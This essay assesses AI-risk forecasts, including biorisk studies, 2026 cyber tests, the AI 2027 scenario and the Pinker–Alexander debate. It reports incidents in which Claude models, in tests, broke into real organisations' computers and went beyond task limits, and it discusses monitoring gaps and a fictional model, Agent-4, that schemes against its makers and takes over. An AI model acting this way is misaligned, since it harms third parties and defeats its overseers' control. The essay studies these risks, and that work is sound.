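Two months later, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published forecasts of the danger that concerned Anthropic. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

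Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already five times their headline estimate.

We have good reason not to take the forecasts literally. A forecaster who gives those two figures can consistently assign AI at most a 20% chance of passing the test in time. When AI passes early, she has to decide whether the danger has arrived sooner than she expected or the test was a poorer measure of danger than she thought. A laboratory trial soon suggested that the test was a poor measure.

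In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the work of building a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned each novice to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models without their safety filters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters how many novices would complete the three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

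| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did no better than the other group, though forecasters had expected it to do more than twice as well. The same kinds of people had earlier erred in the other direction, expecting AI to take longer to pass a written test than it did. The low success rates undermine Anthropic's earlier suggestion that the need for hands-on skill might not be much of an obstacle, though these tasks were harder than the ones in its pilot.

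Only nine people finished all three tasks, however, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

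After seeing the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic, nine raised them and 30 did not change them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI had already passed the virology test when the forecasters made their first estimates, so this panel did not share the earlier experts' view that passing it would greatly increase the danger. The forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. This commitment is useful because anyone can repeat the trial with newer models, and those available now are much more capable.

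The cost rule suggests that cheap safeguards were worthwhile even at these low probabilities. The experts in the 2025 study thought the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. They thought it would drop to 0.4% if developers prevented misuse of their models and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths would be a $1 trillion loss, so that drop would be worth $8.5 billion a year. If Anthropic's safeguards achieved 1% of that drop, they would be worth $85 million a year. But the benefit is much smaller if AI gives novices little help, as the trial found for mid-2025 models.

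### The restrictions of 2026

In 2026 the most urgent concern became hacking. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. It was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had built for testing. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, which suggested that the gains were "not limited to a single model family". Anthropic's restraint could therefore delay the danger only briefly, as OpenAI's had in 2019. The delay was more useful this time, though, because defenders with early access can find and repair flaws in their software, whereas readers had no similar way to prepare for fake news.

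The US government then began imposing restrictions itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's order on AI testing disclaims any licensing requirement.

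We can infer almost nothing about whether the withdrawal was necessary from the absence of a disaster during those 19 days. Only the government's evidence could justify the order, and a threshold announced beforehand would have let others check whether the models had crossed it.

Tests late in the year gave clearer evidence about what models can do. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed and that had no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 attempts, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according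 to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is enough to show that it nearly always succeeds under the test's conditions. Real attackers would face harder conditions, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model extra access at the start. The test shows that the model has a dangerous capability for safeguards to block, which the laboratory trial did not show for biology.

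### Models that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet. The models had some evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it.

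In a separate test, the UK institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The models in all these tests ran without the safeguards in the public versions.

The incidents were partly ordinary containment failures, of the sort that laboratory rules for altered bacteria were meant to prevent. But a wrong setting only gave the models the opportunity, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier documents about its models. As at Three Mile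 Island, the people in charge knew about a weakness but had not corrected it before it contributed to an accident.

Writers on AI safety had warned for years that a capable system might pursue the goal it was given and disregard harm along the way, and these events support that warning quite well. The events give much less support to the warning that AI will secretly plan to escape human control. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the models seem to have been trying to complete the tasks people had set them.

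How much a reader should change her mind depends on what she expected. Suppose people who fear a loss of control would have given such incidents a 60% chance by 2026, and sceptics 20%. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should now consider the first three times as likely as the second. That is a substantial change, but it applies to the claim that models will act recklessly, and extinction requires much more than that.

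How often models behave this way is also hard to judge. Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, while the four incidents were found among hundreds of millions of records. The rates differ so much partly because most of those records came from models without internet access, which could not have done the same thing. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people ask a model to break into anything.

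### METR's review of the risk

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of mid-July. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Less than a year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", so the company had raised its estimate. Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that other protections would probably limit the damage if they had.

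The testing organisation METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

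Their doubts about detection matter because a clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the test often misses faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If a test catches such faults 99% of the time, a clean result cuts that chance to 0.1%. If it catches them only half the time, the chance after a clean result is still about 5%. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this danger, and that models may have learned during training to do well on the tests without becoming safer.

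An assurance based on a model's limited ability also stops holding as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but added that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any power it has. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Their blunt criticism is some evidence that they were not simply protecting the company, but it does not resolve Gyges's concern about power, since Anthropic could refuse access next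 time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

### Telling a successful safeguard from a false alarm

When no disaster follows a safeguard, the safeguard may have prevented one, or the danger may have been imaginary. Epidemic forecasts show how hard it is to tell which from the outcome alone.

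| Situation | Risk of an epidemic per year | Chance of no epidemic in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives novices little help | 0.3% | 97% |
| AI helps, and safeguards work | 0.4% | 96% |
| AI helps, and there are no safeguards | 1.25% | 88% |

After ten years without a catastrophe, nobody could tell the first situation from the second. Even if every safeguard were removed, the next decade would probably also pass without one, and supporters of the removal would then say that the danger had never existed.

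Better evidence has to come from the steps before a disaster. Researchers can test whether a danger is real by repeating trials like that of Hong and colleagues on each new generation of models, with the models' safeguards removed. If novices with AI still fail as often as those without it, the biological safeguards protect against very little, but a fivefold rise in their success rate would mean there is a real danger to prevent.

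A company can test whether a safeguard works by paying outsiders to try to defeat it, as Anthropic does. It could also publish how many dangerous requests the safeguard blocks and how many of the people blocked had legitimate reasons. Those figures would suggest a real threat if they included many serious attempts to cause harm, and a false alarm if they showed thousands of blocked students and no serious attempts. Similarly capable models that other developers release without safeguards provide another comparison, as rival language models did for GPT-2.

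Monitoring needs its own test, where someone plants examples of bad behaviour and counts how many the monitors find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search left out a set of records. A later search of 481 million records found all four again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about behaviour resembling the known cases, but less so about behaviour that a model tries to hide.

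OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but its staged release passes the second test because it imposed little burden, and the third because it ended when the evidence was reassuring. Anthropic's biological safeguards also pass the second test because they impose little burden. Anthropic's claim that the risk of misalignment is low does not yet pass the first test, because METR found the evidence for it inadequate.

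## AI 2027, a detailed scenario used as a forecast

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because the models could not yet do enough to cause a catastrophe. In April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project had already published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast of how soon that might change. The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month until December 2027, when its AI surpasses the best humans at every kind of mental work. In one of the two endings, AI then kills almost everyone.

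Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has put the chance that AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, so he does not consider such a catastrophe unlikely. His group spent nearly a year on hundreds of predictions, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), and Scott Alexander then helped turn them into a story.

### From automated coding to two endings

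The plot depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The scenario tracks this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Well-defined coding tasks, under careful management | 1.5 |
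| January 2027 | Almost match top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most AI research, with some human guidance | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human at AI research | 50 |

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal a model, which makes OpenBrain and the US government reluctant to slow down. By September the company relies on Agent-4, a model that secretly works against it. Researchers find signs of this, someone leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model.

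In the "race" ending, humans keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut Agent-4 down and build models that are easier to understand, and a small group of humans keeps control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added a hopeful one. AI 2027 recommends neither as a plan.

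Separate forecasting models support the dates. For the period up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For later dates, they relied more on judgement and on about 25 role-playing exercises. *AI 2027* warns that the developments it places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

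The authors also did not think that 2027 was more likely than not, which a reader could easily miss given the title. It was their mode, the single most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

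### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Two events can't be more likely to both happen than either one is to happen, so every event a writer adds lowers the probability of the whole story, unless the event was already certain. The table gives made-up probabilities for five steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | On the story's schedule | At any time |
|---|---|---|
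| AI automates coding | 40% | 95% |
| AI automates the rest of AI research | 60% | 90% |
| This leads to superintelligence | 60% | 90% |
| The superintelligence has harmful aims that nobody corrects | 50% | 50% |
| It takes control | 50% | 50% |
| **All five** | **3.6%** | **19%** |

If there is also a 30% chance that Chinese spies steal a leading model along the way, the probability that the whole story happens on schedule falls to about 1.1%. Yet the theft makes the story more convincing, because it explains why nobody stops AI development.

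The low figure for the story does not refute the warning, as the second column shows. A disaster could come later or by a different route, so its total probability can be much higher than that of any one story about it. Critics can also underestimate the probability of an outcome by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a chance. In August 2015 Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, had about a 2% chance of winning it, based on six stages he would have to survive with a 50% chance at each.

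Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that even professionals break the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. They questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension, so the less likely outcome seemed more than three times as likely.

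Listing the ways something could happen can also make it seem more likely, a related effect that Tversky and Derek Koehler called unpacking. In their 1994 study, students asked what share of American deaths had natural causes said 58%, while those asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes gave figures that added up to 73%. The true share was above 90%, so unpacking made the estimate more accurate. But it also raised the estimate for unnatural deaths from 32% to 53%, when the true share was below 10%. A list of routes to an AI disaster could likewise remind people of real dangers or make imaginary ones seem more likely.

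In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports the same problem among specialists. He asked experts on Canada and Japan for the probabilities of several possible futures, then had them imagine in detail how each might come about. Their estimates rose until they added up to more than one, which is impossible when only one of the futures can happen. Experts who drew on many ideas usually forecast better than those who relied on one big theory, but they were more susceptible to this error.

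These exercises suggest that the danger is at least as great for a scenario's writers as for its readers. *AI 2027* is the product of months spent imagining one family of futures in detail. A simple protection is to spend as long on stories in which AI progress stalls or AI turns out to be easy to control, and then check that all the probabilities add up to one.

### What a scenario can do that a probability cannot

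*AI 2027* gives dated figures for revenue, computing power and test scores, whereas a p(doom) of 20% doesn't show what someone expects to happen next year. Its authors offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. One of them, Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in August 2021. He foresaw $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports, but he expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been.

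A story also exposes assumptions that an argument can leave vague. In *AI 2027*, a breakthrough in early 2027 lets models reason in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. *AI 2027* says that if models still reason mostly in honest, readable English when they automate AI research, misaligned aims will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic. Anyone can watch for whether models still reason in readable English before the danger arrives.

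### The criticism of the timeline model

The psychologist Steven Pinker has attacked the scenario as a whole, but the most detailed criticism was of its mathematics. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model used to predict when AI would automate coding. The model relied partly on METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon had recently been doubling about every four months. One version of the model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

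If the first doubling takes four months, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, has a limit:

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

| Growth in task length | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 times | 40 months | 26 months |
| About 1 million times | 80 months | 35 months |
| About 1 billion times | 120 months | 38 months |
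| Without limit | Never | 40 months |

In the accelerating version, AI can handle tasks of any length within 40 months, so its ability in 2025 and the task length required hardly affect the forecast. titotal argued that the past data gave little support for this curve, and that a graph the authors had published did not match their model.

The authors accepted several of the criticisms. In July 2025 they revised the model, which made its median forecast a year and a half later, and they subsequently corrected the graph. They still defended some acceleration, because an AI that could do any task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a reason to expect the trend to accelerate eventually, but it does not show when. In the December 2025 version of the model, switching to steady growth delayed the predicted arrival of automated coding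 to 2042.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. On those estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he considered roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give 44 months. The new method is easier to interpret, but it still depends on the current speedup, which nobody has measured well.

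### How the predictions have done

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, which gives them an incentive to be generous, but they published the individual predictions and results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% with more data, and in August they put it at 70–90%. Todd found that most forecasters made the opposite error and expected slower progress than occurred.

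| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A leading company with annual revenue of $18 billion by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | Roughly right |

The average combines measures of very different importance. The scenario depends most on AI speeding up AI research, and revenue and data centres can grow on schedule without that feedback loop. The AI Futures Project put progress on this speedup at only about 17% of the predicted pace. It had started from too high an estimate for early 2025, which it later explained was made before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI.

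### The revision of November 2026

The forecasts lengthened in 2025 but began to shorten in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group shortened its forecasts much more on 10 November. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the November update, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

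Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic from five days earlier. METR had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. METR guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the extra speed. That implies

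1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

so AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the lowest and highest estimates, the same sum gives 1.08 and 2.5. Lifland and colleagues calculated that 1.7 would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Someone who fully trusted that model should have doubted the new estimate. Suppose METR's method would yield a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A 4% belief should then rise to only 25%. If the method would yield such a figure only 1% of the time without a real speed-up, the belief should rise to 77%. The forecasters also had good reason to distrust their model, so they could reasonably revise their estimate by more than this calculation suggests. But the size of the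 revision depends on how reliable one considers METR's report, and METR removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the explanation gives AI too much credit. Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. In informal polls, its staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster, but Tadepalli calculates that at even a sevenfold gain, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI's researchers, asked a similar question, would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times. He also points out that the report concerns AI research, so it is no reason to expect that an AI that excels at such research will quickly become better than people at everything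 else. Sceptics had doubted that all along.

Internal company data also point the other way. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), *AI 2027* projected task lengths at 80% reliability that were more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google report for their own work. The error in the published graph may explain part of that gap. But the scenario can be both behind schedule on research speed and ahead of reality on task length, so no single figure for its pace can show how accurate it is.

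In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and others are belatedly accepting what AI companies had been reporting for months.

How much a forecaster's probabilities move can show whether she is responsive or unstable. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if a sound forecaster starts with probability p, the squares of all her later changes should add up on average to p × (1 − p) by the time she learns the answer. If she starts at 20%, that total is 0.16, which a single jump to 60% reaches by itself (0.4² = 0.16). One such jump is normal when there is surprising news, but repeated swings between 20% and 60% would show that she was reacting to noise.

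The AI Futures Project has so far lengthened its forecasts once and then shortened them, and it published its reasons each time. These changes look more like responses to new evidence than instability, though another large reversal in 2027 would weaken that interpretation.

### The part nobody has graded

All these scores concern what AI can do, how fast it improves and how much money it earns, not whether it will try to take control or succeed. The scenario's account of its models' motives is a "best guess", and Agent-4, the first model to plot against its makers, does not appear until September 2027. As with the 2022 tournament, accurate forecasts of AI's progress are only partial evidence that forecasts of the danger are accurate.

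The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real computers provide some evidence about motives, but they resemble an earlier stage of the scenario, in which Agent-3 cuts corners to succeed at its tasks but doesn't work against the company. To support the later chapters, researchers would have to find a model that deliberately sabotaged safety research or trained its successor to serve its own aims.

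### One group to write and another to estimate

The same small team wrote *AI 2027*, built the models behind it, gave the probabilities and graded the results. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing this work. One group would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. Independent insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each catastrophe was and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

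Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. For 2024, the government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta, spreading radioactive caesium across part of the city. They had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Although the attack was hypothetical, the precise location and wind direction let them check which of the affected buildings they had insured.

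If underwriters gave an AI-assisted attack on a power grid a 1 in 200 chance per year and a cost of $50 billion, the expected loss would be $250 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writers should keep adding scenarios, because nobody assigns a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. They expect independent estimates to restrain excessive fear as well, because an implausible story would receive a low probability however well someone told it.

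The proposal would remove an important conflict of interest, since underwriters gain nothing from making a story seem likely, but it would not remove the effects that Tversky, Kahneman and Tetlock found. Carpenter and colleagues want stories rich in causal detail, and an underwriter who reads one may overestimate its probability, as the forecasters did in 1982. The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only the easier half of the task, because it asked insurers what the attack would cost and not how likely it was. A second set of underwriters could estimate the probability of the broad outcome without reading any story. If they gave a grid failure a lower probability than the first set gave one detailed version of it, the story would have misled at least some of its readers.

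*AI 2027* passes the first test fairly well on AI progress up to mid-2026, but nobody can yet judge its account of a takeover. It passes the second because it cost little to write. The industry-wide pause that its authors now urge would cost far more, and the case for it depends largely on claims that nobody can judge yet. The scenario passes the third test because its authors published their errors and revised in both directions, although the November revision relied heavily on one report.

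## The extinction warnings of autumn 2026 and the question of motive

Nobody can yet check whether a very capable AI would try to take control. Much of the public argument in the autumn of 2026 was therefore about the people who warned that it might, and what they stood to gain.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. The same month Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he put the chance above 10% within a decade but judged current models low-risk.

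On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, published a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill, which has not become law, to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

None of these people saw extinction as a remote possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers it the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) call it "the expected outcome".

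Hubinger's figure spread quickly, and not always accurately. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data supported it, but she also described it as the chance of extinction by 2030. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker had doubted such warnings since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thought formal debates rewarded clever insults and depended on who was in the audience. Alexander answered his arguments on 6 October, and Pinker replied on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

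In an earlier essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker treats AI as proof that knowledge, reason and purpose need no immaterial soul, so he does not think minds are beyond the reach of machines. He objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to a machine that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

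Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that one will eventually surpass people. He added that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, psychologists have found the same pattern in rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason for that to happen just below the human level.

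The correlation among AI models is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer phones have both better cameras and faster processors, but that doesn't show that a single quality produces both. Alexander's argument doesn't need the correlation, though, because a machine that surpassed people at programming, persuasion and planning for three unrelated reasons would be just as hard to control.

He has more trouble with Pinker's point about observation and experiment. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. But mathematicians don't need laboratories, so this success is little evidence of how quickly AI could learn things that require experiments. An AI designing a weapon would have to wait for test results. The delay could make a takeover slower and easier to notice, but it sets no upper limit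 on what AI can learn.

Dan Williams, a philosopher who mostly sympathises with the sceptics, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He argues that the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will change the world, but not the direction of the change. He knows of no argument that decisively rules out superintelligence arriving soon, and thinks governments should take account of that possibility.

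Alexander also attacked Pinker's record on AI, citing statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 that he says show Pinker doubting AI would get much better. In the 2022 discussion, the psychologist Gary Marcus had shown that language models failed simple questions, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

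Alexander is not a neutral judge of his opponent, but another participant's account from 2022 agrees with his. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker had been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities.

This record is a good reason to discount Pinker's views about what AI will be unable to do. It is much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would be dangerous. On that question, Pinker has long argued that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things, and that people who expect AI to seek power are imagining it as an ambitious man. Alexander answers that training can give a machine goals its builders never intended, according to the summary in Robbins's (2026) satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The 2026 test incidents fit this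 answer, because the models did not need a desire for power to break into real systems.

### Moods with decimal points

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. Harford (2026) made the same complaint that autumn in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggesting that people who find the question too complicated make up a number.

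In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker attributed the mood to people worried about AI starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding "one dubious assumption after another". This fairly describes some detailed scenarios, but not a broad estimate like Hubinger's, which covers every route to extinction. The broad estimate's weakness is that it lists no steps, so a critic can't find the faulty one.

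Pinker's third argument is that alarm may do harm. In *Enlightenment Now* he gave the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of a disaster that came from fear of a worse one. In the history of AI, fear of nanomachines led Yudkowsky and others to try to speed up the development of superhuman AI. But alarm about AI has also persuaded people to fund safety research, which is far less risky. Whether a warning does harm depends largely on how its audience responds, and some of the people who took the early warnings most seriously founded AI companies.

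### Were the warnings marketing?

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the threat of extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Alexander's essay on corporate plots distinguishes three versions of this theory. Companies may be advertising their products, reasoning that a machine that could kill everyone must be good enough for office work. They may be distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism. Or they may want regulation that only a few large companies could satisfy.

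His best evidence against all three is that people with nothing to sell are also worried. Most of the AI researchers in the surveys described below are academics, and about half of them give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is less independent than Alexander suggests, because he had worked at Google for about ten years, but he left in 2023 to speak about the danger. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.

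The concern is also older than the companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. A 62-page transcript survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about companies racing each other and neglecting safety. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would coordinate with an international body.

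This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. Their publicity may still have commercial motives, because a company can exaggerate a warning that its leaders sincerely believe, or time it for commercial gain. But the warnings have been a risky advertising strategy, since the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw the product that the leading companies are trying to build.

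### People who built AI because they feared it

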